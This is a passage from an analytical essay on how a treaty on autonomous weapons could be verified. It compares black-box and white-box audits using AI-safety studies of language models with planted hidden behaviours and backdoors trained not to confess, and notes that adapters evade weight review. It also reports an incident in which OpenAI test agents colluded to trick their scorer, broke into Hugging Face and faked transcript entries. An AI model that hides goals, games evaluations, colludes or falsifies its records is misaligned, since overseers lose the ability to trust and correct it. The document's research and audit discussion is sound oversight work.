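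But older treaties had to deal with hidden contents too. A missile can look the same whether it carries a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Several Cold War treaties avoided this problem by limiting or banning whole classes of missile, whatever they carried. The parties gave up some conventional missiles that nobody was especially worried about so that the rule would be easier to check.

### Limits on visible features

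Lamberth and Scharre suggest doing the same for AI. A treaty could restrict features that are easy to see and hard to change, such as a weapon's size, weight, endurance or payload, without regulating its software. If states feared swarms of small drones that hunt people, they could ban all armed small drones, because a rule that allowed only "dumb" ones would require inspectors to distinguish them from drones that can hunt people.

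The broadest ban would cover every armed vehicle without a crew. Gubrud and Altmann thought this would be straightforward to verify, because most such vehicles have no room for a crew. Inspectors could also look for bomb bays, machine guns and attachment points under the wings. In 2024 Altmann still considered this the best solution but no longer a realistic one, because around 40 countries had armed drones and would not give them up soon.

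A narrower limit might be more acceptable, but it would have to cover the weapons that cause the concern. A payload limit of 50 kilograms would not cover a three-kilogram drone carrying a grenade. A ban on small armed drones would, but people can attach a grenade to a commercial drone in a workshop, and an inspector who arrived before then would see only a commercial drone. The approach seems more promising for large, expensive weapons that few states can build and nobody can improvise.

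Lamberth and Scharre also propose rules on observable behaviour, such as how an autonomous warship should act near other ships. Any navy could watch for violations without knowing which algorithm the ship used. However, an update could change the ship's behaviour at any time, and some uses of AI have no visible behaviour. For example, a rival could not see what role a computer played in a state's nuclear command system.

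### Testing, restraint and checks after an attack

A state might be reluctant to rely in battle on an autonomous mode it had never tried. Gubrud and Altmann argue that powerful autonomous weapons would probably need extensive testing while operating autonomously, and that large-scale testing is hard to hide. Gubrud expected national intelligence agencies to notice any programme big enough to be a strategic threat.

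This is plausible for a swarm of a thousand drones that coordinate an attack on a fleet, which would need exercises at sea that satellites could watch. It is less convincing for the single drone. Its targeting network could run in the background during ordinary remote-controlled missions, while engineers compared its choices with the operator's without letting it fire. Those missions would look legal from outside, and they probably would be legal under a treaty that banned only autonomous attack. The engineers would still have to test what happens when the computer fires, but they could do some of that in simulation and the rest in a few flights on a closed range.

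States also keep some rules that nobody verifies. Gubrud and Altmann cite the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers, which states regularly respect even though the bans have no compliance measures. Even the US commission recommended seeking pledges from Russia and China that only humans would authorise the use of nuclear weapons. It admitted that nobody could verify such pledges but thought they could still be stabilising, because a state that believed its rivals were not automating launch decisions would have less reason to automate its own.

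Lamberth and Scharre give a reason to be careful with this argument. They cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which found that compliance with the laws of war depended heavily on reciprocity. When one side broke a rule, the other almost always did too. Reciprocity works best when each side can tell what the other has done. Blinded soldiers are evidence that a blinding laser was used, but a truck destroyed by an autonomous drone looks the same as one destroyed on an operator's command. Each side might therefore suspect the other of cheating without being able to prove or disprove it.

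Altmann accepts that inspectors practically cannot confirm in advance that a drone is unable to attack autonomously. But he thinks they could check afterwards, with adequate certainty, whether a person controlled a particular attack, using tamper-proof records that each state would keep. A state could still hide an autonomous mode, but it would risk detection only when it used the mode. The sceptics would still be right that disclosing software cannot verify compliance, though this would matter less to the treaty.

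### Objections that governments have raised

In 2024, Altmann found it striking that verification was not yet prominent in the debate over autonomous weapons, though it had been in earlier arms control. The objections reported in 2026 fit that description. In March, Al-Monitor (2026) reported that Russia and the United States, among others, were making the familiar argument that existing law is sufficient. In October, the Russian foreign ministry official Oleg Postnikov repeated it and added that a total ban was premature because states had not even agreed on what "artificial intelligence" meant. *Russia, US reject a ban on autonomous AI weapons* (Kitson, 2026), which reports his remarks, does not include verification among his objections.

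A technical solution to verification would therefore be unlikely to win over these governments on its own. Altmann warns that states have sometimes used doubts about verification as a pretext for opposing arms control. But such doubts can also matter in their own right, particularly in the United States, where ratifying a treaty takes a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Verification was a major issue when the Senate rejected the nuclear test ban treaty in 1999. The government then commissioned studies of the technical questions, published in 2002 and 2012, but by 2024 the United States had still not ratified the treaty.

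The difficulty of verification would also depend on what a treaty prohibited. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, wants to ban autonomous weapons whose functioning and effects people cannot adequately understand, predict or control (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). To enforce that ban, inspectors would have to confirm that they had the right software and then judge how well anyone could understand it.

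## The case for full access to the model, and what experiments show

An inspector who knows which network a drone runs still has to find out what that network does. Many researchers who audit AI systems think this requires access to the weights as well as black-box tests.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest statement of this view. It covers civilian audits, in which a company lets outsiders examine a product it would rather keep private. An arms inspector is in a similar position to these auditors, though a state may have more to hide than a company and may be trying to mislead her.

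### Why tests can miss a violation

A network's weights and code determine its response to every input, including those nobody has thought of trying, but a test shows its response to only one. Testers can't try every input, so, as Casper and colleagues point out, they have to guess which ones matter. Ordinary tests have proved unreliable at finding hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off.

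Suppose the drone's network wrongly selects an ambulance in one of every 1,000 scenes it is likely to meet. An inspector who tests it on 3,000 random scenes has a 95% chance of seeing the mistake at least once (1 − 0.999^3000 ≈ 0.95). If the mistake happens in one scene in a million, the chance falls to 0.3%. If the state has trained the network to attack anything beside a certain pattern of lights, the tests won't expose this unless the recordings include that pattern.

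Tests also don't show which part of the system produced a result. If the drone doesn't select an ambulance, the inspector can't tell whether the network recognised it or a separate filter blocked the choice. An engineer could remove such a filter in minutes. Casper and colleagues add that a developer who knows the tests in advance can correct the outputs on those tests without fixing the underlying fault.

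With the weights, an inspector can search for failures instead of waiting to come across one. Let s(x) be the network's confidence that image x shows a permitted target. The gradient, ∇s(x), is a list with one number per pixel, which gives how fast the confidence would rise if that pixel became brighter. Starting from a picture of an ambulance, she changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the confidence:

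new x = x + ε·∇s(x)

Here ε is a small number that sets the step size. She repeats the step until the network classifies the ambulance as a tank or she gives up. With the weights, a computer can find the whole gradient using about as much computation as a few runs of the network. With only the outputs, the simplest method is to brighten one pixel at a time, which takes 10,000 runs per step for an image of 100 by 100 pixels. If the state reveals only the network's final choice and not its confidence, most of those runs will show no change.

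Casper and colleagues argue that such searches find rare failures more reliably, and that a network that passes them deserves more trust than one that has passed only weaker tests. The inspector would still have to judge which failures matter, because the search may produce speckled images that no camera would record.

She could also retrain the network briefly to bring out abilities it has but does not display. For example, a network that supposedly recognises only vehicles might learn to pick out people after seeing 50 photographs, which would suggest it already had most of what it needed. This would partly address the sceptics' worry about overnight updates, since it measures how small an update would be enough to bring out such an ability.

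Besides the weights, Casper and colleagues want auditors to see the training data, source code, documents and the developer's own test results. They call this outside-the-box access. Auditors can use these materials to trace faults to their source and decide what to test. Casper and colleagues think auditors could get most of the benefit of white-box access without taking a copy of the model, by running any analysis they liked on the developer's machines.

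While lobbying the European Union over its AI Act in 2021, Google said there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends such black-box testing more carefully. It argues that the results reflect how the system would behave in practice, and that the same methods work for any kind of model. On this view, black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit, and the open question is when auditors need more.

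However, the limits of interpretability tools weaken the argument for giving auditors the weights, since an auditor who has them may still be unable to work out which outputs to worry about. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that a developer can plant some behaviours that no efficient test can find. To try to find out how much the weights help when something is hidden less perfectly, researchers have planted something in a model and given auditors different kinds of access.

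### Searching language models for planted behaviour

In 2025 Anthropic ran an auditing game in which teams looked for a language model's hidden objective. According to Goyal, Cen and Ho's *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), a team with the weights and training data found the objective, while a team that could only send inputs did not. This fits the case for full access, but it doesn't show whether the weights or the data made the difference, because the successful team had both.

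A much larger experiment followed in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, February 2026). The researchers trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model from Meta, to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country. Some versions learned the behaviour from conversations that displayed it and others from documents that described it, and the researchers then trained each version not to confess, using one of two methods. These combinations gave 56 models.

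The auditor was also an AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each model at length and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers ran each combination of model and tools 16 times.

| Tools the auditor had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many samples of the model continuing raw text | 58.0% |
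| Chat, plus many samples of the model writing the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many replies whose opening words the auditor dictated | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus adjusting the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box. They worked because a second AI model wrote many varied prompts for them; without those prompts, the same techniques did no better than chat. Most white-box tools did worse. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had learned from conversations, these tools made almost no difference. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model.

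Some white-box tools did find useful evidence in the weights, but the auditor ignored it, could not tell it from noise, or failed to turn it into a guess. Human experts, or a stronger model than Claude Haiku 4.5, might have used the same evidence better. But an inspectorate would face the same difficulty, because it would also have to work out what a system does from a list of activations.

How developers trained a model mattered at least as much as the auditor's tools. The best tool succeeded in over 80% of runs on models trained on documents. It helped only modestly on models trained on conversations, and the gain largely disappeared when those models had the stronger training against confession. A state with something to hide could use these results to choose the training that auditors found hardest.

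An arms inspector could not use these tools on a drone, either, because a network that recognises vehicles has no user whose next message it could write. She also could not accuse a state on the basis of ten guesses when at most one is right, so she would have to check each one separately.

### Which questions need access

The value of access also depends on what the auditor wants to know. In November 2026 Goyal and colleagues tested this by training small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied how much of the target model the auditor could access, how many queries it could make and how large the auditor was.

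The first task was to estimate whether a model treated two groups of people differently on average. More queries and a larger auditor reduced the error substantially, while access to the model's internals rarely helped. This is unsurprising, because the task concerns average outputs, and a black-box auditor can already see outputs. Similarly, an inspector who wanted to know how often a drone's network mistakes buses for trucks in ordinary conditions would do better to ask for more test images than for the weights.

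In the second task, which is closer to arms control, the developer sometimes cheated by answering a query with the model's response to a different input. In the drone's case, the inspector would submit a video of an ambulance, and the state would return the network's answer for an empty road. Goyal and colleagues chose the substitute inputs so that the false answers looked plausible. They scored the auditors on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect detection.

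Auditors that saw only the model's final choice scored about 0.5, however many queries they made. Seeing the raw score behind the choice added 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer another 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05. Even with everything visible, the average was only about 0.7. The models were tiny, with five inputs each, and a developer could try to fake the internal numbers too. An inspector with her own copy of the weights could avoid relying on the developer's numbers by running the network on her own computer. She would need to know that the weights matched the drone's, but she would not need to understand them.

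In the third task, auditors had to tell whether a language model's reply was a lie. Access to one hidden layer made the largest difference, and deeper layers added little. Auditors scored 0.90 on average with 3,000 examples and no hidden layers, 0.92 with only 100 examples and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 examples and one hidden layer.

These auditors had learned from models instructed to lie. When Goyal and colleagues tested them on other kinds of lie, the average score with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For one kind, in which a model under pressure picks an answer it would not normally give, the score was close to guessing, and greater access to the model lowered it slightly. The extra detail probably helped the auditors learn the peculiarities of the lies in their training examples. An inspector who built a detector from known violations would have the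 same trouble if a state invented a new kind of violation.

Goyal and colleagues suggest that auditors and companies could negotiate for more queries or computing power to make up for less access. That could work for measuring average error rates, but it would not work for catching substituted answers when the auditor sees only the model's final choice, because no number of queries raised the score above guessing.

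### AI auditors that can calculate

In other experiments in late 2026, Liu and Yang (*Computation, not weight access*) trained networks of 105 to 38,401 weights to predict deaths among simulated patients with bleeding around the brain. In some networks they planted an odd relationship, such as a risk that began to rise once a meaningless laboratory value passed 6. They then asked GPT-6 Astra, a leading AI model from OpenAI, to explain what each network had learned.

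Given the weights as text and no tools, GPT-6 Astra found the planted relationship every time in networks of 353 weights. At 3,457 weights it became unreliable, and under the basic instructions it found one of the two kinds of relationship in only one run out of three. It wrote that it could not complete all the arithmetic it had planned. When Liu and Yang let it run calculations, it found the relationship in all 39 runs, on networks of up to 38,401 weights, and raised no false alarms in 21 runs on networks with nothing planted. It did equally well whether it could calculate with the weights or only query the network for predictions.

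This is the clearest evidence that auditors don't always need the weights. But the networks had at most 20 inputs, each with a name and a known range, and the planted relationships affected many patients. An auditor who can choose thousands of queries can map a network like that almost completely. The drone's network may have 10,000 pixels as inputs, and a trigger could involve any combination of them, so being able to calculate helps much less when the auditor doesn't know which combination to check.

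Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, also had GPT-6 Astra audit models trained on real stroke patients' records. They planted one flaw in each of 24 models, for example by lowering the predicted risk for a particular group, and mixed these with eight clean ones. GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs using only queries, typically in about 15 minutes.

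It also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed. Most of the failures described something that was in the model but too slight to count. In 15% of all the checkable reports, the program could not find what was described. A script that Liu and Yang wrote for the three types of flaw found all 24. An inspectorate that knew exactly what a treaty banned could sometimes write such a script, and would then have less need of an AI auditor.

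### Reviewing a change in the weights

Because armies update their software, an inspector may have to review a change to an approved network rather than a whole new one. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) deals with a civilian version of this task. A team has a model it trusts and receives a modified copy from a supplier, with a few sentences on the purpose of the change. The team wants to know whether the change does anything else that could be dangerous.

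Bulut planted a rule in some of the modified copies. When a prompt contained a secret phrase, these copies wrote code that sent its web requests to an address ending in "invalid" instead of the correct one ending in "test".

The review compared the weights before and after the modification without running any text through either model. A script calculated which words the change pushed the model towards and listed the strongest effects on one page. A large language model then read the page alongside the supplier's description and reported anything the description did not cover. In one case, the page showed that where the model was about to write "test", the change favoured "invalid". None of 22 harmless modifications had that effect.

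It flagged 40 of the 47 altered models and described the planted rule correctly in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean ones. When Bulut deleted the rows that revealed the rule, it flagged none of the 47, so its detections had depended on that evidence. It flagged only one when the supplier's description said the redirection was intended. A treaty inspector would have to make the same distinction, because the same behaviour might be a violation in one weapon and a declared, legal function in another.

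Even here, reading the weights worked no better than running the model. Bulut also ran the original and modified models on six example tasks and listed the words the modification had made more likely. With that list, the same language model caught 46 of the 47. This comparison requires the original model and its word probabilities, so it takes more than ordinary black-box access.

### What a flag or a clearance would mean

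Suppose a treaty body had these same error rates when reviewing modified networks, and 1 in 100 networks violated the treaty. Reviewing 10,000 networks would produce roughly the following results.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violates the treaty | 85 | 15 | 100 |
| Complies | 217 | 9,683 | 9,900 |
| Total | 302 | 9,698 | 10,000 |

The chance that a flagged network is a real violation is the number of flagged violations divided by all the flags:

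(0.01 × 40/47) / (0.01 × 40/47 + 0.99 × 7/320) ≈ 28%

So more than two-thirds of the flagged networks would be compliant. The review wrongly flags only about 2% of compliant networks, but they far outnumber the violating ones. Of the 9,698 cleared networks, 15, or about 0.15%, would be violations.

These results would be useful if everyone understood them. If the chance of a violation is 1% beforehand, a flag raises it to 28% and a clearance lowers it to 0.15%. A 28% chance is a good reason to look more closely, but hardly enough to justify publicly accusing another state. The false-alarm rate also comes from a small sample, and statistical error in that rate alone could put the 28% anywhere from about 16% to 45%.

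The starting figure, that 1 in 100 networks violates the treaty, is also an assumption, and states would disagree about it. If the figure were 1 in 10, 81% of flags would be correct and 1.7% of cleared networks would be in violation. A government that already distrusted its rival would treat the same flag as near proof, while the rival's allies could reasonably call it a probable false alarm.

An inspector's job would be harder in a real state than in Bulut's experiment. The main experiment used a very small language model, with 270 million weights. In a brief trial on a model with a billion weights, the method flagged all nine altered copies and none of the 27 clean ones, but that is too few copies to settle much. The method also assumes that the inspector has a trusted original to compare with, some harmless modifications of her own and an honest description of the change. In an arms inspection,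 the state under suspicion would supply the original and write the description.

The 40 out of 47 result also applies to only one kind of alteration. The reviewer caught 11 of 16 models that sent requests to a look-alike address and none of 12 in which the planted rule changed a single character of the address. Bulut tested the planted rule in 48 adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that modify a model without altering the original ones. The reviewer flagged none of them from the weights, though it caught 41 by comparing outputs.

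A state that knew this would use an adapter. If all 100 violators in the example used one and the false-alarm rate stayed the same, every violation would be among the 9,783 cleared networks. A cleared network would then have about a 1% chance of being a violation, the same as before the inspection. Bulut also did not test an attacker who knew the method and tried to evade it. A treaty partner would probably know the inspection procedure in detail because it would have helped negotiate it.

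### Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk claims

AI companies have recently let outsiders examine their systems and records. These reviews give some idea of how useful access is when nobody has planted something for the reviewers to find. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, set out claim by claim why the company thought its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning aims or conduct that their developers did not intend. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October.

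For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report. They describe their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have redacted the review or stopped its publication but did neither, and its comments led only to minor changes in wording and method.

Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July 2026, but they attributed this mainly to the limits of what the models could do, and less to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence had suggested.

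Working only from documents, Jurkovic and colleagues could find weaknesses in Anthropic's reasoning but could not check the facts behind it. If Anthropic had misreported a test result, the reviewers would have had little chance of noticing unless it contradicted something else in the report. An arms inspector who received only a state's own safety assessment would have the same problem, and less reason to assume good faith.

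METR has since gained much deeper access. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff would get nearly the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk team, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic also gave them equipment and workspace, and it cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

The first results appeared on 5 November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic let METR share its broadest conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Anthropic also let METR disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what was missing. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations,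 and researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained unsure what it showed as a whole.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on the same access, agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. An outsider could not easily have reached such a specific disagreement from published material.

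Deeper access gave METR better evidence, but the public could not see that evidence, so readers had to take more on trust. Under a treaty, an inspector with full access to the weights might be able to tell other governments only her conclusions. That may be enough for governments that appointed and trust her, but a government that suspected her of bias or incompetence would have no way to check them.

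### The investigation of the Hugging Face breach

The second case began with an actual failure in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models and datasets. OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI then invited two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate how the agents had behaved.

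The three spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices and answered seven questions agreed in advance. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning the agents wrote out as they worked, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). But Goyal and colleagues note that the three could not query the main model involved. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes this model as an internal prototype that the company had never intended to release.

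Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for ways to trick the program that scored them. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly because they hoped to learn how the scoring worked. Inspecting the weights or running standard tests probably wouldn't have revealed this behavior, because it depended on how hundreds of agents influenced each other over several days.

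The investigation could not show whether the prototype would do the same again in other circumstances, because nobody outside OpenAI could run it. The investigation's terms also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the damage and earlier incidents during training. Almost all the data came from the week of 7 to 13 July, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, but Wijk and colleagues wrote that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise.

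Three people could not read so much material in six days, so they relied heavily on AI. SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* reports that they used about $400,000 worth of computing credits from OpenAI. They admitted that their AI agents had much worse judgement and reliability than human researchers. A company eager to learn what went wrong has some reason to supply good tools, but an arms inspector would be unwise to rely on analysis software from the state she was inspecting.

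The transcripts were not entirely reliable either. Some agents believed that the scoring program would read their transcripts, so they developed ways to make it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. Wijk and colleagues found such false entries in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. All were small and easy to notice, and they seemed meant to fool the scoring program, not people. The agents also tried to rewrite earlier entries, but the investigators saw no case in which an agent changed the original records behind the transcripts. If an agent had done so, the investigators might have reconstructed a false account of the attack, because they had no access to the model to check it against.

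## The case for checking human control instead of the algorithm

A ban on autonomous weapons is mainly a rule about who decides to attack. An inspector might enforce it without knowing how a drone's network recognises a tank, as long as she can establish that the missile fires only on a person's command. Gubrud made this argument in 2014, accepting that checking a ban on autonomous weapons "as such" might be impractical, but he thought inspectors could check a requirement for accountable human control over each use of force.

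There are two main proposals for doing this. Mittelsteadt proposes checking a weapon before it is in use, by examining the routes through which a command can reach the launcher. Gubrud and Altmann propose checking after an attack, using sealed records of who gave the order. Neither method assesses how well the AI works. A drone whose network kept presenting buses to the operator as tanks could pass both checks, so a treaty that also limited errors would still need tests of the network.

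### Separating the AI from the launcher

Inspecting all of a drone's software fails partly because any unread program might control the weapon. Mittelsteadt avoids this by dividing the drone into open parts, which he calls verification zones, and closed parts, which he calls quarantine zones. The inspection has five steps:

1. The parties agree which functions AI must not control. Here there is one, the release of the missile.
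2. The state opens the parts that carry out this function and lets the inspector examine their code and hardware.
3. The state may keep everything else closed. The inspector presumes that every closed part contains AI.
4. She checks that the open parts contain no forbidden AI, then traces every connection through which they can receive instructions.
5. If an instruction to fire can come from a closed part, she cannot clear the drone. If it can come only from open parts that lead back to a person, she can.

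The scheme depends on the presumption in the third step. With ordinary disclosure, a state can benefit from leaving a program out of the files. Under this scheme, an unread part counts against the state unless the inspector can see that it has no way to fire the missile. The state also doesn't have to reveal which of its systems use AI, information it may want to keep secret.

In the example drone, the fuel system, camera, navigation and targeting network could all stay closed. The inspector would open the firing circuit and look for connections to the other parts. If no wire or radio link connected the targeting computer to the firing circuit, even indirectly, the computer could not fire the missile, whatever software it ran.

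Most drones need some connection, though, because the missile has to receive a target position and the operator's command arrives by radio. Mittelsteadt would filter this connection with a checkpoint, a small program that admits only certain instructions from certain sources. The strictest kind accepts instructions only from a person. A mixed kind, which he calls a "centaur checkpoint", also accepts some harmless information from AI.

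| Source | Instruction | Strict checkpoint | Mixed checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Fire | Admits | Admits |
| Targeting computer | Target position | Blocks | Admits |
| Targeting computer | Fire | Blocks | Blocks |

Every instruction has to pass through the checkpoint, so the inspector can concentrate on it. Mittelsteadt expects the checkpoint's code, unlike the targeting network, to be short and simple enough for the inspector to understand.

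He left the design of checkpoints to engineers, and some of the details are difficult. The drone's radio would probably be a closed part, so the inspector would have to assume it could invent commands. The operator's console could prevent this by adding a digital signature to each command, a code that only someone with the console's secret key can produce. Each command would also need a number that works only once. Otherwise a closed computer could save a genuine command to fire and send it again an hour later.

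The mixed checkpoint could also miss a change of target. Suppose the operator approves an attack on a tank, and the targeting computer then sends the position of a bus. The checkpoint would receive a valid command from a person and a permitted message from the computer, so it would allow the attack. To prevent this, the operator's signed command could include the tank's position, and the checkpoint could reject any other. But if the tank is moving, the missile needs new positions every second, and these come from the computer. Limiting how far the position may shift would help, but it might not catch a switch between two vehicles a few metres apart on the same road.

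Mittelsteadt thinks states would refuse to open the operating system and would leave it in a closed zone. But an operating system can usually alter any program it runs, including a checkpoint. The checkpoint would therefore need its own processor and its own open software, as would the part of the ground console that signs commands. If the console stayed closed, a computer there could sign the order to fire instead of a person.

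Mittelsteadt concedes that many current weapons are too interconnected to divide in this way, and that a checkpoint might slow them down. He answers that states could introduce the design gradually, as they develop new weapons. He points out that arms control has required slow and expensive changes before. In 2021 the United States was still carrying out its obligations under the Chemical Weapons Convention, 24 years after joining. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because that treaty required states to give up their chemical weapons, while Mittelsteadt's proposal would require them to redesign weapons they wanted to keep. Introducing the design gradually would also leave today's drones out of the scheme for many years.

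Opening the firing circuit would also show a possible enemy how the weapon accepts commands. Mittelsteadt recognises this cybersecurity risk and expects states to keep their most secret technology out of the open parts. A well-designed signature scheme should remain secure even if everything about it except the key is public, but the wiring and ordinary code around it might still contain mistakes an enemy could exploit.

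### Searching for AI chips

A state that refused to show any code might still let an inspector carry out Mittelsteadt's search of the hardware for specialised AI chips. These chips do many calculations at once, use less precise numbers to save time, keep memory close to the processor, and have circuits for multiplication and addition, which make up most of a neural network's computation. If the firing circuit has no such chip and no connection to a part that has one, AI probably does not control it.

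Mittelsteadt calls this a blunt method, best suited to a first look. Its main weakness, which he concedes, is that ordinary processors can run neural networks too. A compact image recogniser may need about 500 million multiplications per image, so processing ten images a second would take five billion, which the ordinary processor in a modern phone can manage. Mittelsteadt expects the search to work better on large, expensive drones, whose owners would want the fastest possible reactions.

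Wreckage from Ukraine supports part of his reasoning. Ukrainian investigators have found Nvidia Jetson Orin modules in cheap Russian drones. These modules cost only a few hundred dollars and contain the kind of graphics processor he counts as an AI chip. So builders use specialised chips when they can get them, even in the small drones where he thought an ordinary processor might be enough.

But the chip does not show who makes the decision. Litnarovych's *Ukraine Reportedly Shoots Down Russia's New AI‑Powered Shahed‑136 Drone* described wreckage from June 2025 that had both a Jetson Orin and a radio modem, which let operators in Russia fly the drone manually from up to 150 kilometres away. Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin* quoted the Ukrainian general Vladyslav Klochkov as saying that the MS001, a variant with the same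 module, "sees, analyzes, decides, and strikes without external commands". An inspector who found the module in a warehouse could not tell which description applied without seeing the software or the connections.

### Storing a hash of the inspected code

An engineer could replace the checkpoint's code as soon as the inspector left. To detect this, Mittelsteadt proposes that the inspector keep a hash of the approved code and compare it with a new hash of the installed code on each later visit. For a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to construct a different program with the same hash. The state also loses no secrets if someone steals the inspector's records.

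She would have to read the drone's memory with her own equipment, because if the drone reported its own hash, an altered program could send the old value.

Hashing works better with zones than with the drone as a whole. A hash of everything would change with every ordinary update, such as an improvement to the navigation, while a hash of only the firing circuit and checkpoint would stay the same. The inspector wouldn't need to review these updates, because she had already presumed that the closed parts contained AI. This removes many of the false alarms that Lamberth and Scharre worried about.

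She could also check a large fleet without visiting every drone. If a state had altered the checkpoints on 50 of its 500 drones, a random sample of 30 would have about a 96% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 0.96). This works only if the state lets her choose the drones and the 500 are the whole fleet. The state could also alter all 500 the day after a visit, so random visits deter cheating only if it lasts long enough for someone to notice.

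*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses a more continuous check. It is mainly about tamper-resistant devices for AI chips in data centres, but suggests that similar devices might one day give assurances about the decisions of drones. A state could still stop the verification at any moment and break its commitment, but the arrangement might be stable if both sides wanted it and each could respond in kind when the other withdrew.

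### A sealed record of each attack

The tamper-proof records that Altmann favours come from a scheme that he and Gubrud proposed in 2013 and that he updated in 2024. Gubrud and Altmann assume that the treaty would set up an organisation to collect evidence and investigate complaints. For a missile strike on a truck, their scheme would work roughly as follows:

1. The operator and the responsible commander each have a physical key containing a code for their identity. The weapon will not work without the keys.
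2. The console records the video and data that the operator sees, the operator's hands on the controls, and every command.
3. At 14:03:09.4 the operator orders the drone to fire. A device on the console stores this time and a hash of the record around it.
4. At 14:03:09.9 the missile leaves the drone. A device on the drone detects the launch and stores the time and a hash of the drone's own data.
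5. The console sends its hash and time to the drone, which stores them as evidence that the two were in contact.
6. The state keeps the full records. The treaty body collects only the hashes and times, either during inspections or over a secure connection.
7. Months later, the treaty body asks for the full records of certain attacks and hashes them itself. The results should match the hashes it already has.

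Gubrud and Altmann call the devices "glass boxes" because everyone would know their hardware and software. The full records would go into ordinary black boxes under the state's control. In Altmann's version, the treaty body would choose which attacks to review, either at random or after a complaint. He expects the review to wait until the records no longer matter to the fighting, though probably not much longer than a year.

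The treaty body could do some checking without full records. Each launch recorded on the drone should follow a command from a registered console. A launch with no such command would suggest that the drone had fired by itself. In the example, the launch comes only half a second after the command, so the drone's and console's clocks would have to differ by less than that. If the drone's clock were a second slow, a lawful attack would appear to have started before the operator ordered it.

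Matching hashes prove that the state has not changed the record since the device sealed it, but the record could have been false from the start. A state could feed the console false video or have a computer imitate the operator's commands. Gubrud and Altmann admit that it is hard to prove that a particular person gave a command, and faking video of someone's hands has become much easier since 2013.

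But the state would have to prepare the false record before or during the attack, so it couldn't wait to see which attacks led to complaints and invent an operator only for those. To conceal 200 autonomous attacks, it would need 200 convincing records. A clear inconsistency between any one of them and the drone's data, or anything witnesses or enemy radar had observed, could expose the deception.

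Altmann says the scheme would add little to the cost of a remotely controlled weapon, because armies already record such attacks and hashing software is widely used. This is convincing for a large drone that fires missiles and returns to base, but less so for a small drone that costs a few hundred dollars and explodes on its target. Gubrud and Altmann also want every remotely operated weapon registered and its device inspected periodically. Russia and Ukraine have each built more than a million drones, so a treaty body could inspect only a small sample.

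In 2024 Altmann wrote that the scheme still needed development, simulations and a systematic study of how states might cheat. Neither his scheme nor Mittelsteadt's seems to have had a public trial on a weapon. *A-Tag* (2026) describes a civilian system that comes close to one part of Altmann's scheme. It hashes a file, checks that a live human is present, and only then has a secure chip sign the hash. On a drone console, this could make it harder for a computer to pose as an operator. But the system deliberately does not identify the person, so the console would still need the operator's and commander's keys.

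### Evidence that a state does not have to supply

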